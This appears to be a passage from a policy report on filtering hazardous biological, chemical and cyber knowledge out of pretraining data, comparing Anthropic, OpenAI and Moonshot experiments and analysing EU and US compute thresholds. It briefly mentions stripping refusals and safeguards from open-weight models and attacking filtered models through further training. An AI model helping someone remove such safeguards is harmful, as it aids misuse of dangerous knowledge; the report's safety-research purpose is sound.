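A company with its own corpus and code can run a filtering experiment without anyone publishing theirs. Anthropic reported one in August 2025, the same month *Deep Ignorance* appeared. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and the other on filtered text. They drew the filtered set from a larger initial pool so that both sets had the same number of documents. Unlike those in *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models therefore didn't have to repeat text to make up for the removed documents.

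The team first compared several ways of recognising harmful documents. They had no labelled collection, so they generated one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote harmless documents by answering ordinary science questions, and a version without refusals wrote harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP. The best classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of the forbidden content. Its F1 score was 0.96, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of harmful documents a classifier finds with the share of flagged documents that are harmful. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94, and the team used it because running Sonnet over the whole corpus would have cost too much.

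Chen and colleagues also tried adding a prompted classifier, the type that had scored best, as a second step after the small model. The language model trained on the resulting text did slightly better on the harmful questions than one trained without any filter. This result is a good argument for training matched models, because the classifiers' test scores had suggested that the second step would help. Chen and colleagues suspect that those scores were misleading because the artificial test documents were too different from real training text.

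With the small classifier alone, the score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, each with a margin of 0.4 points. As a share of the score above guessing, this is

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33 per cent

At the chosen setting, the team found no significant loss in general knowledge, science, code, prose or mathematics. The drop on WMDP is well outside the margin of error but small in absolute terms. The unfiltered model scored less than 9 points above guessing, so filtering could not lower its score much.

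Chen and colleagues give the model's size only as "medium". They don't state what share of the documents they removed, and they mention no plan to release the models or the data. They leave resistance to further training as a question for future work. Testing this taklittle computing, so other researchers could do it on Anthropic's models if they had the weights.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's results with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models released in August 2025, were less favourable. According to the model card, OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biology, using filters it had built for GPT-4o. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI also cut the text from several biology datasets by about half.

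To see whether cutting biology data from gpt-oss's training had made a difference, Wallace and colleagues compared the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that does about as well on general tests but whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. They first trained o4-mini to stop refusing, using the same material as for gpt-oss, so that refusals would not distort the scores. They expected o4-mini to be better at biology, but the two models performed similarly, and the researchers concluded that cutting the data had had no substantial effect.

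They also suggest that if halving the biology data did so little harm, an attacker may not gain much by training gpt-oss on the missing half. That follows if the documents OpenAI left out resemble the ones it kept, but it would not apply to more specialised text.

This comparison is much weaker than those behind the EleutherAI and Anthropic results, which it appears to contradict. The two OpenAI models are not a matched pair, so some other difference between them could have hidden an effect. Wallace and colleagues also identify the difference as the halving of the biology data, not the filters taken from GPT-4o. If o4-mini's training text went through similar filters, the comparison does not measure their effect. Halving a dataset is a mild intervention, because a fact that appears in twenty documents will still appear in about ten, whereas the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* aimed to remove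 all twenty.

OpenAI could find out by training gpt-oss again with the full biology data, but the larger model took 2.1 million processor-hours, about 134 times as many as a *Deep Ignorance* model. At $4 an hour, retraining it would cost $8.4 million. The smaller gpt-oss model took a little over a tenth as many hours, so retraining it would cost somewhat under $1 million. A well-funded outside laboratory might be able to afford that, but it doesn't have OpenAI's training data.

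OpenAI did let METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, review the methods that Wallace's team used to estimate how dangerous gpt-oss could become in an attacker's hands. OpenAI reported adopting nine of METR's 17 recommendations. METR considered six of the 17 urgent and believes that OpenAI at least partly addressed all six. For example, one test on laboratory protocols had overestimated the models' performance, and OpenAI corrected it and ran all the models again. A review like this can make tests of a finished model more reliable without the company publishing its corpus, but it can't supply the missing unfiltered model.

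#### Moonshot

On 24 October 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model of about 3 trillion parameters (Mint, *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills*, 2026). The company had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training corpus and from the simulated tasks used in later training. It was trying to preserve general programming skills without releasing a model more capable of cyberattacks than any before it.

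K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and a similar version without these measures scored 90.5 per cent, according to The Indian Express. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures. If the score is the share of tasks completed, the filtered model failed twice as often as the unfiltered one. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, so filtering offset only part of the gain between the two models.

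Even if the figures are accurate, they don't isolate the effect of filtering the corpus, because Moonshot also changed the practice tasks. The 9.5-point loss might come from training on less text about vulnerabilities or from less practice at exploiting them. To separate the two effects, Moonshot would need a third version of the model with only one of the changes.

Moonshot planned to publish K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November. Neither The Indian Express nor Mint reported any plan to release the comparison version. With only K3.1 Pro's weights, outsiders could test its cyber skills and see how quickly further training improves them, but they could not confirm the 9.5-point difference.

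### What it takes to check a result

The table compares what each developer has made public about its experiment.

| Developer | Compared with | Score without and with filtering | Amount of text removed | Models for outsiders to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI and partners | Matched model | 43% and 34% on 868 WMDP-Bio questions (weak filter) | 8.42% of pretraining documents, 4.96% of annealing documents | Both |
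| Anthropic | Matched model | 33.7% and 30.8% on WMDP questions | Share not given | No release mentioned |
| OpenAI | o4-mini | Similar in biology | Several biology datasets cut by about half | gpt-oss, without a matched model |
| Moonshot | "Similar version" | 90.5% and 81.0% on an internal cyber test | Not reported | K3.1 Pro planned, comparison version not mentioned |

The simplest check is to download the filtered and unfiltered models and repeat the tests. This takes no training data, so a company could release both sets of weights, keep its corpus secret, and still let outsiders confirm the scores, try new questions and attack the models with further training. But outsiders would have to take the company's word that the models differ only in the filtered text. The bigger obstacle for a company may be that it considers the unfiltered model dangerous.

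Outsiders also need the data and the recipe to check that the filter caused the difference. They could then look for other differences between the two corpora or train the models again. Retraining would also show how much the scores vary between runs, which *Deep Ignorance* did not establish. But training a new pair of models the size of its models would take about 31,000 processor-hours, or $125,000 at $4 an hour. Few people will spend that much, so most of the checking will consist of tests on the published weights.

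Results that nobody can check still have some value as evidence. Chen and colleagues describe their method, give margins of error and report a filter that failed, which is more than a company would need to do for publicity. They also found an effect in the same direction as EleutherAI did, using a different corpus and filter, which makes both findings more believable.

But the lack of openness makes it hard to resolve disagreements. OpenAI found no clear effect where Anthropic and EleutherAI did. The reason might be the mild treatment of the biology data, the unmatched comparison, the size of the models or the choice of tests. An outsider with OpenAI's corpus and code could investigate each of these at a smaller scale. With only the gpt-oss weights, an outsider can't tell which of them matters. Companies also decide which experiments to report, so the published results may not be typical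 of what they find.

### Money, hardware and labelled data

Open data and code don't guarantee that anyone will use them. Pythia's corpus and training code had been public for more than two years when *Deep Ignorance* appeared. In their blog post, O'Brien and colleagues say that the effect of filtering on dangerous abilities went unstudied for so long, though the idea is simple, because few organisations study pretraining in public. Universities and non-profits have mostly been unable to afford it. Companies have the processors and the expertise, but they disclose little because of competition and copyright.

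Anthropic's study, which came out within days of the post, shows that companies will sometimes publish this kind of work. It otherwise fits the explanation, because Chen and colleagues left out most details of their data. O'Brien and colleagues are hopeful that falling processor prices and better software will bring more outside researchers into the field. However, a group that had their code and corpus, but not their $476,000 contract and donated processors, could have run only a much smaller experiment.

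Researchers also need examples of the text they want to remove. O'Brien and colleagues say they assume access to labelled examples, and they got theirs from WMDP, which didn't exist before 2024. Most subjects have no comparable collection, and Anthropic's experience suggests that artificial documents are an imperfect replacement. Labels for a new subject might therefore be harder to obtain than the corpus.

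### Can a stack be fully open if its most hazardous part is withheld?

Research that depends on openness has restricted access to the material that matters most to the experiment. O'Brien and colleagues withheld, "in an abundance of caution", the documents their filters removed, and only people who register can get the labelled WMDP papers.

Withholding the removed web pages has little practical effect on other researchers. The pages are still in DCLM, the public corpus they came from, so the team withheld only the record of which ones it removed. A researcher who has registered for the WMDP papers can rebuild the filter from the published method and get a similar set of removed documents. Registration slows access and leaves a record of who has the papers, but it doesn't stop qualified people from checking the work. For the same reason, it protects against casual misuse more than against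 a determined attacker.

The filtered models never trained on the removed documents, so all of their training data can be public. The unfiltered model did train on them, so it could not be fully open if they were unavailable everywhere. Outsiders could then retrain only the filtered model, but they would need both to measure the effect of the filter.

*Deep Ignorance* used proxy knowledge instead of truly dangerous text, so O'Brien and colleagues could be relatively open about their data. A team working with truly dangerous text could not responsibly release the full corpus or the unfiltered model's weights, because both would contain what the filter was supposed to keep out. The team could still call its models open under a definition that accepts a detailed description in place of the data, like the Open Source Initiative's, but nobody else could repeat the comparison between the filtered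 and unfiltered models.

Controlled access might solve part of the problem. A government institute could hold the hazardous documents and the unfiltered model, and run tests for other researchers. Those researchers would still have to trust the institute's results, much as they now have to trust Anthropic's, but the institute would have no product to sell.

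## Do rules for frontier models cover research models of this size?

Anyone who trains and publishes matched models has to check whether AI law gives them duties as a developer. O'Brien and colleagues almost certainly have none for the *Deep Ignorance* models. Each model took about a third of the computing at which the European Union starts to treat a language model as general-purpose, and about one three-thousandth of the amount that defines a frontier model in California. However, several OLMo models are above the EU threshold, and better-trained models in a repeat of the *Deep Ignorance* experiment would be too.

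### How rules select models

Legislators want to regulate models that don't exist yet, so their rules identify models by tests rather than by name. The most common test is training compute. Developers know roughly how much they will use before a run begins, and anyone who knows a model's size and the number of training tokens can check the figure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call compute "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but describe it as the most suitable measure for now.

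California's SB 53, a 2025 law, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. A foundation model is one designed for general use and adaptable to many tasks. The *FRONTIER Act*, a 2026 US House bill that Congress has not passed, uses the same figure.

American rules often add a revenue test for developers, so that the most expensive duties fall on companies that can afford them. In California, the heaviest duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A university that trained a frontier model would have only the lighter duties.

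Other tests concern the model itself. Regulators may ask whether it can do many different tasks, how well it performs in general or on a dangerous subject, or whether the developer has released it. The EU's AI Act combines several of these tests. A developer has duties only if the model is general-purpose and on the European market, and has many more if the model also carries what the Act calls systemic risk.

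### One *Deep Ignorance* model against the thresholds

The comparison depends slightly on how one counts. O'Brien and colleagues' figure of 3.14 × 10²² FLOP corresponds to the processor time multiplied by the average speed they measured:

15,632 hours × 3,600 seconds × 558 × 10¹² FLOP per second ≈ 3.14 × 10²² FLOP

The 6PD formula gives about 2.3 × 10²² floating-point operations. The European Commission allows developers to estimate compute from the hardware or the model's design. The legal result is the same with either figure.

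| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Share reached, measured compute | Share reached, 6PD |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU draft guidelines, April 2025 | 10²² | 314% | 226% |
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | 31% | 23% |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 0.31% | 0.23% |
| California SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | 0.031% | 0.023% |

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act describes the California and New York laws and Illinois's SB 315 as closely related. A state would have to set its threshold more than 3,000 times lower than California's to cover a *Deep Ignorance* model.

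The *Deep Ignorance* models came closer to being covered in Europe. The European Commission published draft guidelines for consultation in April 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. The draft set the threshold for general-purpose models at 10²² FLOP, which every *Deep Ignorance* model would have exceeded. In the final version that July, the Commission raised the threshold to 10²³ FLOP. According to a footnote, several of the draft's reference models fell below the new threshold, but academic groups and research non-profits had trained them for research only, and officials decided that such models were not typical of what the Act should cover. *Deep Ignorance* appeared the following month, and its models fit that description well.

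But a model below the line still counts as general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The *Deep Ignorance* models might also count because of their size. They have nearly seven billion parameters, and one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that accompany its articles, suggests that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general.

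The argument is weak because the *Deep Ignorance* models were trained on comparatively little text. The Commission's billion-parameter reference models took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Even the lowest figure is more than twice the compute of a *Deep Ignorance* model. The *Deep Ignorance* models also had no instruction training and perform modestly on general tests, so they are poor candidates for an exception. However, the guidelines are only the Commission's reading of the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice could read it differently.

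To meet the criterion in the European guidelines, a model must also generate language, or images or video from text. The larger Evo 2 genome model took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6PD formula, 22 times the threshold, but it generates DNA sequences. The Commission puts models of weather or physical systems outside the scope even at 10²⁴ FLOP, and it would probably treat Evo 2 the same way. That is reasonable for a rule about general-purpose models, but it means the rule gives little protection against a specialised biological model, however much compute went into it.

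### Do the models in a suite count together?

A filtering project trains several models, and its total may cross a line that none of them crosses alone. O'Brien and colleagues carried out four pretraining runs of 500 billion tokens and at least six annealing runs of 50 billion:

(4 × 500 billion) + (6 × 50 billion) = 2.3 trillion tokens

At the measured 8.32 operations per parameter per token, training took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is over the European threshold of 10²³ for a general-purpose model. The 6PD formula, which assumes 6 operations per parameter per token, gives 0.95 × 10²³, just under the threshold.

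The law counts each model separately, so the total across models doesn't matter. But one model can include several sets of published weights. The European Commission considers that a model begins with its large pretraining run and includes everything the same developer later does to it. On this reading, the 18 published *Deep Ignorance* models count as four, one for each pretraining run.

The largest of the four began with the strongly filtered pretraining run. The team annealed the result in two ways and also produced versions trained on false biology documents. Even if each of the two false-document versions took another full annealing run, the total would be 700 billion tokens:

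8.32 × (6.86 × 10⁹) × (7 × 10¹¹) ≈ 4.0 × 10²² FLOP

This is still 40 per cent of the threshold. The definitions in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act likewise count later fine-tuning as part of the original run, but they don't add together separate runs by the same developer.

#### Starting from someone else's model

Different rules apply to researchers who modify another group's published model. In the EU, they normally become responsible for the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Annealing one of the *Deep Ignorance* checkpoints takes a tenth of the compute needed to pretrain it. The pronoun experiment on Pythia repeated 7 per cent of training, or 21 per cent in its longer version. Attacks on a filtered model use far less. A researcher could therefore do any of this, even with a general-purpose model, without taking on the developer's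 duties. A researcher who exceeded the limit would have to document only the modification and the data used for it.

The American definitions contain no such fraction, which could matter to people who test safeguards on very large open-weight models. A university might briefly fine-tune a model that already took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. California's definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which points to the original company, not the university. The FRONTIER Act is less clear, because it covers an entity that "has trained" a frontier model and counts the original run together with a developer's fine-tuning of an earlier model. Congress probably doesn't intend to make the university a frontier developer, but the drafters could say so more plainly.

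### OLMo and larger filtering experiments

Ordinary research models such as OLMo now come close to the European compute threshold. The table estimates training compute with the 6PD formula, using the developers' rounded figures and the longest training run reported for each size.

| Model | Parameters × tokens | Estimated FLOP | Multiple of 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, largest | 12B × 0.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10²² | 0.2 |
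| Olmicro, largest | 2.7B × 5.3 trillion | 8.6 × 10²² | 0.9 |
| OLMo 7B (2024) | 7B × 2.5 trillion | 1.05 × 10²³ | 1.05 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7B × 4 trillion | 1.7 × 10²³ | 1.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 7B × 5.9 trillion | 2.5 × 10²³ | 2.5 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13B × 5 trillion | 3.9 × 10²³ | 3.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 32B × 6 trillion | 1.15 × 10²⁴ | 11.5 |

The 2024 model and the largest Olmicro model are so close to the compute threshold that a different way of counting compute could move either across it. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 are clearly above it at these sizes and can do a wide range of tasks, so they meet the Commission's criterion for general-purpose models. None of these models comes near the thresholds for the most powerful models. OLMo 2 32B took about an eighth of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and little more than a hundredth of California's threshold.

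A successor to *Deep Ignorance* could easily reach 10²³ FLOP. The unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model has less virology knowledge than OLMo 2 7B, and the obvious remedy is longer training. A model with the same 6.86 billion parameters would reach 10²³ FLOP after about 2.4 trillion tokens by the 6PD formula, or 1.75 trillion by the team's measured compute per token, and OLMo 2 7B was trained on more tokens than either figure.

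Cost limits how much more computation researchers can use. At the speed O'Brien and colleagues measured and a price of $4 per processor-hour, 10²³ operations cost about $200,000. The longer-trained successor, on 5 trillion tokens, would cost about $570,000 per model, and a model the size of OLMo 2 32B about $3.2 million. Reaching the EU's threshold for systemic risk would cost about $20 million, and the American threshold about $200 million. A filtering experiment needs at least two matched models, and Ai2's entire $152 million for open AI infrastructure would not cover one at the American threshold.

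Newer processors will reduce these costs, so research groups will eventually be able to afford training runs that reach the thresholds. But today, a group could train matched models many times larger than those in *Deep Ignorance* and still have no duties under American frontier laws.

Even an experiment at the scale of OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model might stay below the European threshold for systemic risk. Training that model took about 134 times as many processor-hours as training a *Deep Ignorance* model. If the processors did the same amount of useful computation per hour, the larger gpt-oss model took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of the threshold.

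### What the EU's exceptions leave in place

A research model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP may still be exempt from some or all of the European duties, because the AI Act has exclusions for research and a separate exemption for open-source models. A licence that helps a developer claim one can weaken its claim to the other.

#### The research exclusions

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act excludes models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Article 2(8) also excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. According to the recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the legislators did not want to interfere with scientific work at this stage, but the Act applies as normal to any system that goes on the market as a result.

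A team can therefore train and test matched models in private without taking on any of the duties that apply to general-purpose models. But outsiders can't check the results if the models stay private.

Publishing weights may end the protection of Article 2(8). The European Commission lists a first upload to a public repository for direct download as an example of placing a model on the market. This applies even if the download is free or the developer is based outside Europe. EleutherAI and Ai2 distribute their models through Hugging Face, which is such a repository.

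However, the Act only counts a model as made available if it is supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". The Commission's examples don't include a non-profit that uploads a model solely for other researchers. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product law, non-profits can be engaged in commercial activity, depending on factors such as how regularly they supply a product and what they intend. EleutherAI has a good argument that one set of experimental models is not commercial. Ai2's position is less certain, because it regularly releases models that businesses can use, including versions trained for conversation.

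Article 2(6) might exempt a model even after publication, because the exemption depends on the model's purpose, not on whether it has reached the market. But research must be the model's "sole" purpose, and a normal open-source licence lets anyone put the model into a product. The developer can reply that its own purpose was research, whatever others do later, but the text doesn't make clear whose purpose counts.

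A developer could try to remove the doubt by licensing the model for research only. That would strengthen its case under Article 2(6), but the Commission lists research-only licences among those that do not qualify as open source. If the research argument failed, the developer would not have the open-source exemption either. An open licence is therefore the safer choice for a model like OLMo, which people use for many purposes. This choice matters little for an experimental model below 10²³ FLOP.

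#### The open-source exemption

An open-source developer of a general-purpose model escapes some duties but not others:

| Duty | Applies to a qualifying open-source model? |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | No |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | No |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | No |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes |
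| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, the developer must let people obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model for free, and must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. The exemption does not apply if the model carries systemic risk.

A fully open project can easily write the data summary because it has already published the data. The copyright policy may take more work, because the developer has to identify and respect rights holders' reservations against text and data mining. A group that trains on web text collected by someone else must find out how the collector handled those reservations.

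The exemption does little to encourage full openness, because a company that publishes its weights but keeps its corpus secret gets the same relief as Ai2. The European Commission kept the two remaining duties because open releases often reveal little about training data, but the required summary contains far less than a researcher needs to filter a corpus and train on it again.

The conditions allow some caution with hazardous models. A developer may verify, for security, who downloads a model, provided it does not discriminate unfairly, and may add proportionate licence terms against dangerous uses. A team could therefore require registration for an unfiltered model and still qualify, as long as it used the personal information only for security. Otherwise, the Commission treats collecting such information as a form of payment.

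According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025, such as OLMo 2, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. OLMo 3 came out later in 2025, so it does not get the extra time.

### Federal proposals in the United States

#### The FRONTIER Act

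Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists four more sponsors from both parties and shows that the bill went to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science. The bill would create three tiers of duties for developers of models above 10²⁶ operations. The revenue and spending figures are totals for the previous three years.

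| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report when deploying a model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed independent body |

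The revenue threshold for large developers is lower than in the discussion draft of June 2026, which applied its requirements to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). But the new spending requirement would exclude nearly all research organisations, even if one trained a frontier model.

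The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Neither this power nor the reporting duties would apply to smaller models. The official in charge could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover research models.

Under the bill's definitions, releasing the weights of an existing frontier model can count as a substantial modification, which requires the developer to publish a new report. Giving a model to an outside group mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. A company could therefore let researchers test the unfiltered twin of a frontier model, a comparison missing from company research, without publishing the report that a public release requires.

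The bill would also stop states from imposing new requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's office says this provision is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. Replacing those laws with the federal rules would not affect models the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, which fall below the compute threshold either way.

Another part of the legislative package could make more difference to small models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it would override, for three years, state laws on how developers build AI. These include California's AB 2013, which the article says requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. AB 2013 has no compute threshold, so it may apply to research models that Californians can download. A fully open project could meet this requirement with little effort,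 but the law means a developer can't safely assume that small models are outside every AI law.

#### After the November elections

In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a full House vote in December. The elections then gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends, it will lapse and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

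Trahan is reworking it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also require more incident reporting, and disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement. None of the reported changes lowers the compute threshold.

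New legislation therefore looks more likely than it did in the summer, and it looks likely to be stricter for large companies. Its effect on small research models is harder to predict because several groups are preparing proposals. Leadership Now Project, an association of business leaders, has called for the government to have the power to halt deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. That power could depend on a model's abilities, its compute or both, and each option would affect research groups differently.

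#### Voluntary testing

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary programme in which companies submit their most advanced models for government review. On 4 August, officials told leading American companies that the programme would not cover open-weight models, according to Bloomberg's sources in *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (The Straits Times). The government had not published the framework and might keep it private, so outsiders couldn't check the exact terms.

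The discussion concerned powerful Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, not academic releases. A *Deep Ignorance* model would have been outside the programme anyway, since it is not an advanced model and participation is optional. The decision matters more for evidence about large-scale filtering, because if the government doesn't test open-weight models, it won't independently measure what a filtered one such as Kimi K3.1 Pro can do.

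### Mandatory testing with an exemption for weaker models

The decision was a setback for Dario Amodei, who wants the government to test powerful models whether or not their weights are open. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, he wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He proposed mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before any sufficiently capable model is released. He also praised industry proposals that would entirely exempt less capable models, "such as those from startups and academia".

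Amodei argues against a ban because American businesses would stop using the banned models, while someone planning an attack could still download them. A test would at least show whether a particular model is dangerous, and whether a method such as a removable module has made it safer. He accepts that testing would work only if other countries, including China, took part.

Critics suspect a commercial motive, since companies that sell closed models stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open ones. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among those who warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules would end up protecting the largest companies from competitors. An exemption for weaker models answers part of the criticism, because small developers would not have to pay for tests, but it doesn't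 help a competitor whose open model is powerful enough to need them.

The case for exempting research on filtering is strong. A model with less knowledge than those already available gives an attacker little extra help, while testing and paperwork could use up much of a small group's budget. The experiments also produce evidence that regulators need to judge whether companies' filters work.

The main argument against a fixed exemption is that the same amount of compute produces more capable models as training methods improve. The Commission can change the AI Act's thresholds for this reason. A small model trained on a concentrated collection of hazardous text could also be more dangerous than its compute suggests. An exemption for universities would be harder to defend than one for weak models, because a model's danger doesn't depend on who trained it.

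### Would a capability test catch the unfiltered model?

Filtering experiments compare two matched models, one trained on filtered data and one deliberately left with the knowledge that filtering is meant to remove. A rule based on compute treats both models alike, but a rule based on biological knowledge might cover only the unfiltered one, even though the experiment needs both.

Whether the rules cover a research model of this size depends on what the regulator compares it with. In the EU, a model can be classed as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, even if it took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The European Commission expects this standard to rise as models improve. The unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model scores about 53 per cent on the full WMDP-Bio test, well below the scores of older open-weight models of similar size. It is therefore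 far below the standard and will fall further behind.

A regulator could instead ask how much a model adds to what people can already obtain. The FRONTIER Act takes a version of this approach by excluding from its definition of catastrophic risk information that the public can get in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore could not excuse a dangerous answer by showing that another company's model gives it too. That excuse would be unnecessary for the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model, which learned its virology from public web pages and scientific papers. However, the bill applies this definition only to models above its compute threshold, and a model of this size falls below it.

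A fixed score threshold would be the most likely to cause trouble. If developers had to submit every model that scored above 50 per cent on WMDP-Bio, the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* baseline would just qualify and the filtered models would not. The rule would also cover Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024, and many other models that have long been available to download, so testing the baseline would do almost nothing to reduce risk. A threshold near the scores of today's strongest models would avoid this, but the regulator would have to decide how much knowledge is dangerous, which a multiple-choice score can't show.

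Researchers can calculate a model's compute when they apply for funding, but they can't measure its knowledge until they have trained it. A group might spend half a million dollars on an unfiltered baseline and only then learn that it could not publish the weights without further tests. A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by exempting all models below a certain compute level from testing.

Filtering is also hard to classify under capability rules for larger models. A developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP can argue to the Commission that the model lacks the most advanced capabilities, and may submit details of how it selected the training data. It can't use safeguards to argue against classification. Filtering is a safeguard that removes a capability, so a developer might present it as either a safeguard or a limit on capability. The capability argument would probably fail for a model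 that was weak in virology but equal to the best in everything else, because classification depends on the model's overall abilities.

A capability test should catch one kind of filtering experiment. If a team trained its baseline model on truly dangerous biological text instead of proxy knowledge, the model might give real help to an attacker even if training it took no more compute than *Deep Ignorance* used. The model would fall below all the compute thresholds, but a targeted biological test could detect it.

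## How restrictions could reach the research indirectly

Some rules on who may use, publish or export models, data and processors apply regardless of model size, so they could affect a filtering experiment that no frontier law covers. The table shows the status of the main ones in late November 2026. The effects on filtering research discussed below are inferences from the rules' terms.

| Measure | Status | Whom it binds or would bind |
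|---|---|---|
| Exclusion of DeepSeek from US civilian agencies' systems | In force | Those agencies |
| Wider US ban on Chinese models in government systems and federal contract work | Recommended by two House committee chairmen | Agencies and contractors |
| US licences for deploying models | Scholarly proposals | Developers |
| US rule on chip exports and remote access | Issued 16 November, effective on official publication | Chip exporters and data centres |
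| China's register of technology exports | In force since 16 October | Chinese exporters |
| China's longer list of controlled technologies | Draft | Chinese exporters |
| Access controls on pathogen data | Scholarly proposals | Databases and their users |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Introduced in the US House | Developers of "high-impact" models |

### Open-weight models as tools

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter with Llama 3.3 70B, which has ten times as many parameters as the models they trained. A limit on releasing or using strong open-weight models could therefore affect the filter even if it didn't apply to the trained models.

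A ban on future releases would do little immediate harm. Many people have already downloaded Llama 3.3 and no one can recall their copies, so a team could keep using it for the same work. A ban on use would be more serious because it could also cover models people already have.

A smaller model may be good enough for some of the work. Both Anthropic's team and O'Brien and colleagues sorted documents with small classifiers. But these classifiers were trained on examples that a larger model wrote or labelled, so neither experiment shows that a small model could have done all of the work.

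Researchers will probably need large models most for subjects that have no labelled collection like WMDP's. For these subjects, someone has to produce examples of the harmful text, and commercial chatbots often refuse. Anthropic's team used a version of Claude without refusals. Outsiders can't normally get that version, but they can remove the refusals from an open-weight model. If developers stopped releasing new open-weight models, outsiders would have to rely on ageing ones. Filters for difficult subjects might be worse, but the experiments could continue.

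### The American debate over Chinese models

The strongest pressure for restrictions in the United States concerns Chinese open-weight models. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of these models. The committees' chairmen compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later paid billions of dollars to replace. They also warn that anyone can strip the safeguards from a powerful Chinese model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

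The chairmen recommend banning Chinese models from government systems and federal contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. These measures would not affect most private research, but a university laboratory that used Alibaba's Qwen to label documents under a federal contract might have to switch models. A laboratory with a federal grant might not, depending on how Congress defined contract work. The measures would not have affected the *Deep Ignorance* filter, because it used Llama, an American model.

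A broader ban could also reach training data, though none of the reported recommendations goes that far. The chairmen worry that people can adapt a Chinese model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. If a law treated text written by a Chinese model as one of these products, a project like OLMo would have to trace the origin of its artificial text and labels. That could be a lot of work, because many older datasets and models contributed to OLMo 3.

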